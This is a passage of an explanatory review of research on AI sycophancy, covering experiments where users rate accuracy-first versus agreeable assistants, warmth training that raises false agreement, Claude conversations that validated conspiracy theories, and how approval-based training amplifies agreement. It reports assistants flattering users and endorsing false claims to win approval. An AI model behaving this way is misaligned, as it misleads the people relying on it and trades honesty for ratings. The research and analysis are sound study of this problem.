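Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four assistants from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. The accuracy-first assistant was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid argument, while staying respectful and avoiding needless disagreement. The default assistant had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic assistant was told to look for reasons the user might be right and raise objections very gently, and the strongly sycophantic one was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

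The researchers first measured how well each assistant resisted pressure to agree. They had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract false answers. They also measured how often each assistant accepted the user's framing of a personal situation. The four assistants were about equally knowledgeable, scoring between 53% and 54.5% on a general test that put no pressure on them.

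Then 200 people each talked with one of the four assistants about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each assistant was rated than the accuracy-first one, after statistical adjustment.

| Assistant | Correct on TruthfulQA after pressure | Accepts user's framing | Respect | Satisfaction |
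|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 20% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 50% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 59% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 72% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The accuracy-first assistant was the best at resisting false claims but got the lowest ratings. Participants rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the default assistant, and their trust in it was about half a point lower than for the default.

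The strongly sycophantic assistant was much less accurate under pressure than the default, at 9% compared with about 60%, but participants rated the two similarly. The strongly sycophantic assistant scored 0.03 points higher on respect and 0.12 points lower on satisfaction, and neither difference was significant. Each group had only about 50 people, and the margins of error in the comparisons with the accuracy-first assistant were about a quarter of a point either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit from extra sycophancy, but almost certainly not one as large as the default's lead over the accuracy-first assistant.

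Naveed and Fain stress that the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks. In the rating task, participants discussed policies on which informed people disagree, and they preferred the assistants that argued with them less. None of them rated an assistant after watching it abandon a true answer. Participants penalized independence on contested questions, but the penalty could be smaller on questions with a known answer.

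A second study, with 198 different people, used a more practical task. Participants wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour, and then revised them using the assistant's feedback. An automated grader scored each draft from 0 to 5. The emails improved by an average of 0.34 points with the accuracy-first assistant and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final versions did not differ detectably across the four assistants. On a task this easy, a user who chose the more pleasant assistant over the franker one would have lost very little.

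In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that extra agreement can even reduce people's approval of an assistant. They had 1,500 people make decisions of the kinds economists study, such as how to divide an investment, how much money to give to another person, or how to update an estimate after new evidence. Each person did ten of the 30 tasks. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, consulted an ordinary chatbot, or consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic.

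Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. With the extra instructions, the difference grew to 59 points. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the ordinary chatbot's opening replies with those of 102 other models and found that it was about as sycophantic as average.

Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful (p < 0.01) and less enjoyable (p < 0.05), and they were less willing to use it again (p < 0.10). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference, so the evidence on reuse is the weakest of the three. Reuse is also the most realistic measure, because participants had an incentive to say truthfully whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision. Cheng and colleagues only asked people how likely they were to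 return, without such an incentive.

This does not show that users want disagreement, because Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot that was less agreeable than the ordinary one. They write that current models may already be near the level of validation that users like best. If so, their result and Naveed and Fain's fit the earlier ones quite well. Approval rises as an assistant moves from criticism to roughly the amount of agreement that ordinary models provide, then levels off or falls. Cheng and colleagues' affirming chatbot behaved much like an ordinary model, so its higher ratings than the critical one reflect that initial rise in approval.

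The amount of disagreement that users rate most highly probably depends on the task. Someone deciding how to invest can use an argument against their first idea, and a chatbot that omits such arguments is less informative. Someone who has just described a fight with their sister may want more support. No experiment has yet used the same assistants to measure how ratings change across the full range of disagreement in both kinds of conversation.

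### Questions with a right answer

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) tested agreement on plain facts and found the opposite. The 100 participants answered three questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used standard ChatGPT, and the other half used a customised version that agreed with whatever answer they proposed.

For each question, participants first wrote down their own answer. They had to consult the assistant on the first question, but consulting it was optional on the other two. They then gave a final answer. Carro counted people as trusting the assistant if they consulted it and followed what it said. With the standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people (94%) did this on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 (58%) with the sycophantic version.

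Those 21 people might have left only because they had caught the assistant in a mistake. To check, Carro showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among users of the sycophantic version, 13 of the 25 who saw the answers stayed with it throughout, compared with 16 of the 25 who did not. The second figure, 64%, is still far below 94%, which means many people gave up on the assistant without proof that it was wrong. The results of the trust questionnaires are less clear. Scores for the sycophantic version fell significantly among people who saw the answers (p = 0.0016), but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26).

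Of the 16 who stayed without seeing the answers, 15 said the assistant's responses were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it kept agreeing with them. They still used it and followed it, so a company that looked only at usage would have counted them as satisfied.

This is the only one of the six sets of experiments in which every question had an answer key, so it provides the most direct evidence on the second premise, and that evidence counts against the premise. People who wanted a correct answer were more willing to keep using the assistant that could tell them they were wrong. But the study has serious limits. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated, and many participants took it for a quirk of the custom version or of the prompt they had to use. Carro also discarded 70 of the 170 submissions, some because participants had ignored the instructions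 and others because the sycophantic version had mistakenly given accurate answers. And an assistant that only repeats your guess isn't worth consulting, so some people may have avoided it because it was useless, whether or not they minded the flattery.

Participants in the other experiments were much less suspicious. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to write about their live chats, 7% of those with the affirming chatbot and 8% of those with the critical one described their chatbot as objective or unbiased. Flattery would be harder to spot in these chats, because telling a user that they handled an argument well sounds like a reasonable opinion, whereas a user whose wild guess about Napoleon is confirmed has good reason to wonder whether the assistant checked. Carro's participants may therefore have preferred correction because they could recognize flattery, or because they knew that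 they didn't know the answer. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

The shop owner's price plan falls between these cases. Its arithmetic has a right answer, as Carro's questions did, but the owner asked for better wording, believes the sum is correct, and takes some pride in the plan. None of these experiments tested how people rate an assistant that corrects a mistake they didn't ask it to look for, which is probably a common kind of justified disagreement in everyday use.

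### Differences between users

Average ratings can also hide a split among users. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 45% of people preferred an assistant that didn't take their side. The obvious traits do not seem to predict who has this preference. Cheng and colleagues found that gender, use of AI and agreeableness were related to how people rated the chatbots in general, but none of the traits they measured significantly changed how much affirmation improved the ratings.

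Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral at MIT are studying this question directly, according to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, where the assistant moves its answer towards what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance in the wording. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites a first paper from Raux's team that measures both kinds in leading models. The experiment with users was still under way when LaMontagne wrote. The researchers planned to adjust the assistant's answers using both kinds of sycophancy, and to ask people how confident they were at the start and how much of the sycophancy they recognised.

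The project focuses on economic decisions, where facts matter more than in a family quarrel. It will measure the quality of people's decisions as well as their reactions. The team suspects that the best setting differs from person to person. For example, a new employee who lacks confidence might do better with an encouraging assistant, while an experienced manager might find an assistant more trustworthy without the encouragement.

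## Why disagreement is rated lower: tone, self-image or doubt about who is right

Suppose the shop owner presses thumbs-down on the reply that found the 4% mistake. The reply may have sounded curt, or the owner may have disliked learning that their plan contained an error. The owner may also have been so sure of the sum that they concluded the assistant had miscalculated.

Each cause has a different remedy. If a correction is curt, the company can reword it. If the problem is hurt pride, rewording will help less, and the company may need to ask someone else for a rating or ask the user later. If the user doubts the assistant is right, the assistant should explain its reasoning.

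The three explanations also lead to different predictions. If tone is the cause, friendly disagreement should be rated little or no lower than agreement. If self-image is the cause, the drop in ratings should be largest when the mistake is the user's own and reflects on their ability or character, and it should persist even after they accept the correction. If doubt is the cause, the drop should grow with the user's confidence that they are right and disappear once they can see that the correction is right.

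### Tone

Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from stance in their first experiment with imagined conflicts. They started with GPT-4o replies that sided with the writer of each dilemma. They had GPT-4o write an opposing reply in the same style that followed the forum's arguments, then rewrite both replies in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend without changing the content. Each participant read one version.

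Cheng and colleagues found that the friendly style did not significantly change participants' ratings of quality or competence, or their intention to return. It affected only moral trust (belief in the assistant's integrity), where affirmation had a smaller advantage when the style was friendly.

However, the published figures are consistent with a fairly large effect of tone. By the usual convention for such regressions, the 0.64-point advantage in quality applies to the neutral style. The advantage in the friendly style would then be about 0.20, since the two average out at the raw difference of 0.42. The same calculation for intention to return gives 0.83 for neutral and 0.25 for friendly. With only about 200 people per version, the margin of error on these comparisons is around half a point, so the apparent benefit of friendliness could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that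 disagreeing in a neutral tone lowers users' approval of an assistant, but it is too imprecise to show how much a friendlier tone would reduce that loss.

Users' ratings of an assistant's manners also can't establish whether tone is the reason disagreement is rated lower. Naveed and Fain instructed their accuracy-first assistant to be respectful, and participants still rated it less respectful than the others. People may hear disagreement itself as rude, so some complaints about tone may really be about the assistant's stance.

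Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied tone and stance as 224 Americans discussed driverless cars with versions of GPT-4o. Some versions worked out the participant's opinion and argued for it, while others kept presenting both benefits and risks. Half of each kind paid compliments and half kept to a professional style. The disagreement was mild, since the balanced assistant never argued that the participant was wrong.

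Even so, the balanced assistant provoked more reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is restricting their freedom to decide. Reactance, measured by combining irritation with looking for flaws in the replies, was 2.75 for the balanced assistant and 2.09 for the agreeing one (p = 0.004). Compliments made no significant difference to reactance. But this was a weak test of tone, because participants barely noticed the compliments. They rated the complimentary assistants 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

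Tone did affect how authentic the assistants seemed. When an assistant complimented participants, they found it more authentic if it gave both sides (4.03) than if it agreed with them (3.55). Without compliments, they found it more authentic if it agreed (4.09) than if it gave both sides (3.71). Many participants who got both compliments and agreement were sceptical, and one compared the assistant to a "yes man". Some who got compliments and both sides enjoyed the combination, including one woman who liked that the assistant "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". People can apparently take a mild challenge quite well when the wording is friendly, at least on a subject where few people have much at stake.

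If a company therefore trains its assistant to be warmer, the training can remove corrections the company meant to keep. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy and informality while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

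The warm models answered factual and medical questions wrongly 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a general loss of ability doesn't fully explain the errors. Training three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same replies left their error rates roughly unchanged or lower. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them, had weaker and less consistent effects.

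The researchers suggest one explanation: in the human writing models learn from, warmth often goes together with avoiding hard truths. Whatever the reason, raters who wanted friendlier replies but did not care about agreement might still push a model towards endorsing false claims. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it used warm examples and no ratings. But it does mean that preferences for a pleasant tone and for agreement may be hard to separate in training, even if users can separate them.

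### Self-image

A polite correction can still hurt if it implies that the user is less competent or less decent than they thought. Green, Gino and Staats (2016), in *Shopping for Confirmation*, studied this among people, using several years of records on about 250 employees of an American food-processing company. Employees rated themselves and each other every December and listed their working relationships every January. They were more likely to drop a colleague the following year if that colleague's feedback clashed with their view of themselves. If their job required them to keep the relationship, they looked for new contacts outside their usual circle. Employees who did this performed worse over the next year.

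Those employees might just have thought their critics were poor judges, so the researchers' laboratory experiment is more helpful. They asked 305 students to write a short story and rate its creativity from 1 to 10. Each student then received a partner's review that was two points above or below their own rating. After the higher review, 70.1% wanted the partner's advice in a later trivia game, compared with 56.2% after the lower one. Students who found the review more threatening were less likely to want the advice. Once the researchers accounted for threat, whether the review was higher or lower had no further detectable effect.

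They also report that the penalty disappeared when people could first affirm themselves, which usually means reflecting on something they value about themselves. Doubt about the reviewer can't easily explain this, because thinking about your own values gives you no new information about whether someone else judges stories well.

This evidence comes from a conference poster that leaves out most of the methods. Concerns about data have also led journals to retract several other papers that Gino co-wrote, although Gino denies wrongdoing. The findings are plausible but need confirmation from other researchers.

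The evidence about AI is even thinner. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers deliberately used RLHF to make a model sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. This is one person's account and includes no figures, but it is relevant because self-image should matter most when users are reading about their own personalities.

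Hurt pride can't be the whole explanation, because raters with nothing at stake also favour agreement. Role-playing crowdworkers in HH-RLHF favoured it about as often as Chatbot Arena visitors, who were judging replies to their own prompts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirmation raised quality ratings more when people imagined someone else's conflict than when they discussed their own. If self-image were the main cause, we would expect a larger effect when people discussed their own conflicts. The comparison is rough because people judged a single reply in the imagined conflicts and a whole conversation in the real ones.

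*Tell Me What I Did Wrong* (Finkelstein and Fishbach, 2011) reports that experts seek negative feedback and respond to it. A shop owner with 20 years' experience might be glad that somebody caught the 4%, while a new owner who already doubts their own ability might take it badly.

### Doubt about who is right

A user who cares only about accuracy could still have good reason to rate a disagreeing assistant lower. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) makes this argument about news outlets. Readers usually can't directly check whether an outlet is accurate, so they judge it partly by what they already believe. If a report contradicts something they are confident about, the most likely explanation is often that the outlet got it wrong. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs, and in the paper's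 model this can leave everyone worse off.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant. Suppose a user is 80% sure of one of two possible answers to a question, and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time).

A good assistant contradicts this user in two situations. The user may be right and the assistant wrong (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or the user may be wrong and the assistant right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). That makes 26% in total. For a poor assistant, the corresponding figures are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 44% in total. Since the two kinds of assistant were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

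P(good | contradiction) = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44) ≈ 37%

P(good | agreement) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.56) ≈ 57%

The user's opinion of the assistant starts at 50%, so one contradiction lowers it by 13 points and one agreement raises it by 7. The size of the drop depends on how sure the user is.

| User's confidence in their own answer | Chance the assistant is good, after contradiction | Chance the assistant is good, after agreement |
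|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 47% | 53% |
| 80% | 37% | 57% |
| 99% | 21% | 60% |

The assistant's disagreement is useful to the user even though it lowers their opinion of the assistant. The user was 80% sure of their answer before the assistant replied and should be only 57% sure afterwards, which is a good reason to look it up before acting on it. A thumbs-down would reflect a sensible guess about the assistant's quality, but it would also penalise a reply that may have saved the user from a mistake.

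If the user checks the answer and finds that the assistant was right, their estimate that it is good rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, the same as if it had correctly agreed with them. If they instead consult a source that is right 90% of the time, and it supports the assistant, the estimate is 55%. As the check improves, the penalty for a correct contradiction shrinks from 13 points to nothing, and with a perfect check the assistant gains 10 points. A contradiction that turns out to be wrong lowers the estimate to 20%, so with checking, the assistant is penalized for wrong contradictions rather than correct ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly predict less bias where consumers receive independent evidence about the truth, and say that competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce it.

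The owner can check the correction to the price plan in seconds if the assistant writes "$100 becomes $120, then $96". If the owner follows and accepts the arithmetic but still presses thumbs-down, doubt about who is right is not a good explanation for the rating.

The calculation assumes that the assistant reaches its answer independently of the user's opinion. If an assistant agrees with everybody, its agreement is no evidence of its quality, and users who know this should give it no credit for agreeing. Some users do seem to know this. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, most of them LGBTQ+, and some gave sycophancy as a reason to avoid asking chatbots for personal advice. But one of Sun and Wang's participants, whose assistant had instructions to take his side, noticed that it was agreeing with him and attributed this to his "making good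 points". Users who make that mistake treat the assistant's agreement as a sign of good judgement.

### Telling the explanations apart

Doubt about who is right fits the evidence best on factual questions. Most of Carro's participants presumably had little idea which month Napoleon died in, and going by the table, there should be almost no penalty for contradicting someone who is guessing. They were happy to rely on an assistant that corrected them. The penalty should be much larger for contradicting a firmly held misconception that the person can't check, but none of these experiments measured that.

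It is less clear why people rate disagreement about politics lower. In the experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, people judged disagreeing chatbots to be biased and agreeing ones fair, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument predicts. But many people's political views are also part of how they see themselves, so a threat to self-image could explain the result too. Sun and Wang's measure of reactance doesn't separate the two explanations, because a person with reasonable doubts about a reply would also look for flaws in it.

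Self-image probably matters more in personal conflicts than in the other settings, although doubt is reasonable there too, since the user knows far more about the quarrel than the assistant does. The three-way choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues offers tentative evidence of this, because the neutral assistant did about as badly as the challenging one. If doubt were the only cause, the neutral assistant should have been closer in appeal to the agreeing one, since in the worked example contradiction lowers an assistant's appeal more than agreement raises it.

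An experiment could test all three explanations at once with a problem that many people get wrong, such as the 20% rise and cut. Researchers would recruit people who believe the false answer, record how sure they are, and randomly vary four things:

- whether the reply corrects the mistake or leaves it in;
- whether its wording is friendly or neutral;
- whether the plan is the participant's own or a stranger's;
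- whether the participant sees independent proof of the right answer before rating the reply.

If tone is the cause, friendlier wording should shrink the penalty for correction. If self-image is the cause, people should penalize correction of their own plans more than correction of a stranger's, even after seeing proof that the correction is right, and a self-affirmation exercise beforehand should reduce the penalty. If the cause is doubt about who is right, the penalty should rise with participants' confidence in their own view, be the same for their own plans and a stranger's, and disappear once they see the proof.

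The experiment would need roughly 3,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that one of these changes had halved a penalty of 0.64 points. This assumes that ratings would vary as much as they did in Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts.

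## Approval in the moment and judgement later

Outside experiments, people usually rate a reply before they can find out whether it was right. The shop owner reads the polished price plan, thanks the assistant and presses thumbs-up. Two months later, the January sale brings in $2,000 less than planned.

The owner's opinion of the assistant in February depends on what they have found out. If they blame the shortfall on a slow month, they are as satisfied as before. If they redo the sum, they might turn against the assistant, or decide that the mistake was their own and that they had asked only for polishing. Satisfaction after acting on an answer is therefore better evidence than a thumbs-up only if the user has discovered the mistake. Users can also come to dislike a good answer. If the assistant had corrected the plan and a warm winter had then ruined the sale, the disappointed owner might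 have blamed the correction.

A user's ratings in the moment and their later satisfaction may not match what they say they want in general, or their considered preference, the choice they would make if they knew all the facts. Researchers have measured ratings, later satisfaction and general wishes, but have only indirect evidence about considered preferences.

### Ratings of Claude conversations

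The largest body of evidence on early and later approval comes from Anthropic's own product. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled over 500,000 interactions that users of Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One of Anthropic's models graded each kind of potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe:

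- Reality distortion is at least moderate if the assistant validates questionable beliefs or fails to challenge misperceptions.
- Value judgement distortion is at least moderate if the user regularly treats the assistant as the arbiter of right and wrong.
- Action distortion is at least moderate if the user regularly hands over significant decisions, for example by asking what to do and doing it.

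Reality distortion is the only category that closely matches inappropriate agreement. The others can involve disagreement. For example, an assistant that tells a user to leave their partner could be contradicting them. The uncorrected price plan would probably count as mild, because the grading guide lists failing to correct a mistaken statistic as a mild example.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than rated conversations overall. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across subject areas.

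The researchers also looked for signs in the conversations that the distortion had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up was well below the baseline where users had acted against their own values or taken on value judgements that weren't theirs, but above it where they had taken on false beliefs. Such cases also appear in a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. Some users had sent relatives or partners a message that Claude drafted, and then wrote that they "should have listened to my own intuition". Others had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated, and most of them still believed it.

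This looks like the owner's two possible Februaries, in which approval falls only if the harm becomes visible. But the method itself produces part of the reversal. The grader treated expressions of regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values, and people who write that an assistant made them do something stupid are likely to press thumbs-down. Someone who followed Claude's advice and was glad of it would probably not be in this group, so the analysis doesn't show how often people who act on such advice come to regret it. In the December sample, signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations and signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chat to report how things turned out.

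The higher ratings for potentially distorting conversations are also hard to interpret. Users choose whether to rate, and those who do may not be typical. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been rewarding a well-written letter in a chat that also confirmed an unfair suspicion. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. The grader adds some uncertainty too. It came within one level of the human label more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can move a conversation from mild to moderate, which is the cutoff used in the analysis.

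Even so, if users had noticed such distortion and disliked it, they should have rated these conversations lower than average. This should concern any company that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Severe cases are rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, but The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports milder forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

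### Three weeks with the same assistant

People may tire of an assistant that always takes their side. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks with 1,364 American adults, randomly assigning each to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant were scheduled to have 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers wrote topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. They chose these situations because uncritical support could do real harm there.

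Across the sessions, participants who used the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than those who used the neutral or challenging one. They also found their assistant more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to follow its advice. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, and faster than it did among users of the neutral assistant. The preference for agreement is therefore more than a first impression, although three weeks is short compared with how long people use these products.

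Participants with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference is small. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56 times in 100. The researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance, but as an exploratory measure, and they found no reduction in the time people spent with others.

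Ibrahim and colleagues think participants were comparing their friends with the assistant. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the difference was 0.13 points. An additional experiment with 1,099 people did not support another possible explanation, that the assistant had turned people against their friends and relatives by siding with them in quarrels. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more.

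A company could not discover this downside by asking users later what they thought of the assistant. A participant who found their friends slightly disappointing in the third week had no reason to connect that with a chatbot, and no way of knowing how they would have felt after three weeks with a neutral one. This limits what training on delayed feedback could achieve.

### Agreeable advice can still help

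Taking advice from an agreeable assistant may not always leave people worse off. In their experiment on decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann also measured the gap between the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions, for example towards giving a stranger a lot of money or very little. If chatbots only reinforce people's initial leanings, the two groups should end up further apart.

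Without a chatbot, the groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the ordinary chatbot, which was already fairly sycophantic, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted a wider gap. On tasks with a correct answer, people who consulted the chatbot also made smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations.

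This effect nearly disappeared with the more sycophantic version, which shrank the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, a change indistinguishable from zero. Participants also liked that version slightly less. They gave their ratings before they could have known how most of their decisions would turn out, so approval in the moment can sometimes favour the more informative assistant.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even slanted advice contains information. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, and more than a third opposed it. People who know that chatbots tend to agree can also discount the agreement. Consistent with this, participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less.

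Most of the 30 tasks had no correct answer, however, and moving away from a first instinct isn't always an improvement. The comparison was also with having no advice, so an agreeable assistant could be better than nothing and still much worse than an independent one.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) compared agreeable help with independent evidence. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people who see this sequence guess something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot.

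A sequence such as 8-10-12 fits both the narrow guess and the true rule, so it looks like confirmation but teaches the participant nothing about which of the two is right. Batista and Griffiths show with Bayes' rule why a perfectly rational person could be misled. Suppose that after the first evidence, d₀, people believe each possible rule h with probability p(h|d₀). Each person names one rule, h\*, and the chatbot picks its next example, d₁, from those that h\* would produce. A person who thinks the example is independent evidence updates in the normal way:

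p(h|d₀, d₁) = p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / Σ p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the possible rules h′. If people name rules in proportion to how strongly they believe them, the overall chance that the chatbot produces a particular d₁ equals the denominator, so the two cancel in the average over everyone. The average belief in each rule remains p(h|d₀), so people as a group get no closer to the truth. But each individual keeps seeing examples that fit the rule they named, and becomes more certain of it.

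The results broadly matched this prediction. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column shows how it changed between the first and third rounds.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
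| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The random sequences helped people most but also lowered their confidence the most. Of the participants who saw them, 16% never gave a final confidence rating, the highest share of any group, compared with 2% for the confirming sequences. A company that judged these chatbots by how sure people felt, or by how many finished, would have picked one of the versions that taught them least. Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in their study of policy discussions. Users of the accuracy-first assistant were more likely than users of the default one to end up less confident in their opinions, and they were less satisfied.

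Sequences that contradicted the participant's guess led to only slightly more discoveries than sequences that confirmed it, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.143). Learning that a guess is wrong doesn't reveal the right answer, whereas random examples gave participants a fair sample of what the rule allowed. The choice of examples held people back more than flattery did. A fifth version of the chatbot, instructed to praise people's thinking, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, no worse than the ordinary version's. Every one of the chosen examples fitted the rule, so a user could receive only accurate information from an assistant and still become more confident in a mistake.

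### What people say they want

When people describe in general terms how an AI system should behave, they ask for truthfulness more often than anything else. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from a survey covering 75 countries. Respondents imagined instructing a language model and wrote two to five sentences about how it should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, while most other values each came up in fewer than a quarter.

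Those answers seem to clash with the low ratings that people gave Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant, but people can want truthfulness without wanting to be corrected. When respondents asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues also found that people tend to see a chatbot that shares their politics as unbiased. People can therefore sincerely ask for the truth and still reward agreement.

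The survey answers are also quick impressions, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe as "top of mind" preferences. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Two people independently coded a sample of the answers and agreed only moderately about which values they contained, so the 49% is approximate.

What people say they want from an AI system can also fail to predict which one they choose. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support when discussing a personal situation. They rated emotional support and recognition of their strengths as far more important from someone close to them than from an AI system, and practical advice as about equally important from both. Yet when other participants tried three assistants, most chose the sycophantic one,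 and they tended to say it had understood them best.

Stated wishes may still deserve more weight than ratings in some situations, because a person who writes down how an assistant should treat them is thinking about many conversations at once and has no mistake of their own to defend. But asking for honesty in a survey is easy, and the respondent may not be picturing what it is like to receive it, whereas a person giving a rating is judging a real reply.

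Whether the rating or the survey answer should count for more depends on why the owner pressed thumbs-down. If they wrongly believed the assistant had miscalculated, their general wish for truthful answers is a better guide to what they want. If they understood the correction and still didn't want it, the company learns something from the rating that it didn't learn from the survey answer.

### The charge of paternalism

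A company might decide that its assistant will keep correcting people even though they rate the corrections poorly. Critics could call this paternalism, because the company is substituting its own judgement for its customers'. For example, they could object that a shop owner who asked for better wording is an adult, owns the shop, and didn't ask to be corrected.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues worry about what users approve of, but some of their own arguments are reasons not to override users' judgement. They argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant which replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, even if the intention is good. They also accept that the high ratings in their data could reflect a robust human desire to defer, which they do not consider harmful in itself.

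The usual reply is that users would endorse the correction. The owner wants prices to return to where they started, and the plan fails to do that. Pointing this out serves the owner's aim, and they can still choose to charge $96. Refusing to polish the plan until the owner fixed it would be much harder to defend. The reply works better for facts than for values. Telling someone that a family quarrel was their fault applies a standard of behaviour they may not share, and they might reject it however long they thought about it.

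Companies have no neutral option when deciding which user judgements to train on. A company that trains on thumbs-up clicks has chosen to give more weight to a business owner's opinion of a plan just after reading it than to the same owner's opinion after seeing the accounts.

The reply's weakness is that "users would endorse it" is hypothetical, and a company could claim it about almost anything it wanted its assistant to do, so the claim needs evidence. The closest evidence so far is Carro's small experiment, in which trust in the sycophantic ChatGPT fell significantly only among users who saw the correct answers. That is some sign that people withdraw their approval once they know the facts, though about half of those users kept using it anyway. The Claude ratings cannot settle the matter, because users who still hold a false belief have not had the chance to reconsider.

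Overriding users' preferences is harder to justify when they want personal advice. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, the people who picked the sycophantic assistant had tried the alternatives and weren't making an obvious factual mistake. The researchers still conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that prevention will depend mainly on changing the models. A critic could fairly object that the company should respect these users' informed choice.

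But they were not fully informed, because nobody had told them that such an assistant might leave them less satisfied with their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warning people about the consequences would change their choices. If most people heard the warning and still chose the sycophantic assistant, a company could no longer justify overriding that choice by saying they would choose differently on reflection.

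## How training turns a small preference into a habit of agreeing

Suppose that when a user makes a false claim, raters choose the reply that agrees over the reply that corrects it 55% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how a model trained on those choices can end up agreeing with false claims most of the time, even though the raters' preference is slight. They use the same mathematics to show when training would make a model correct people more.

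### From choices to rewards

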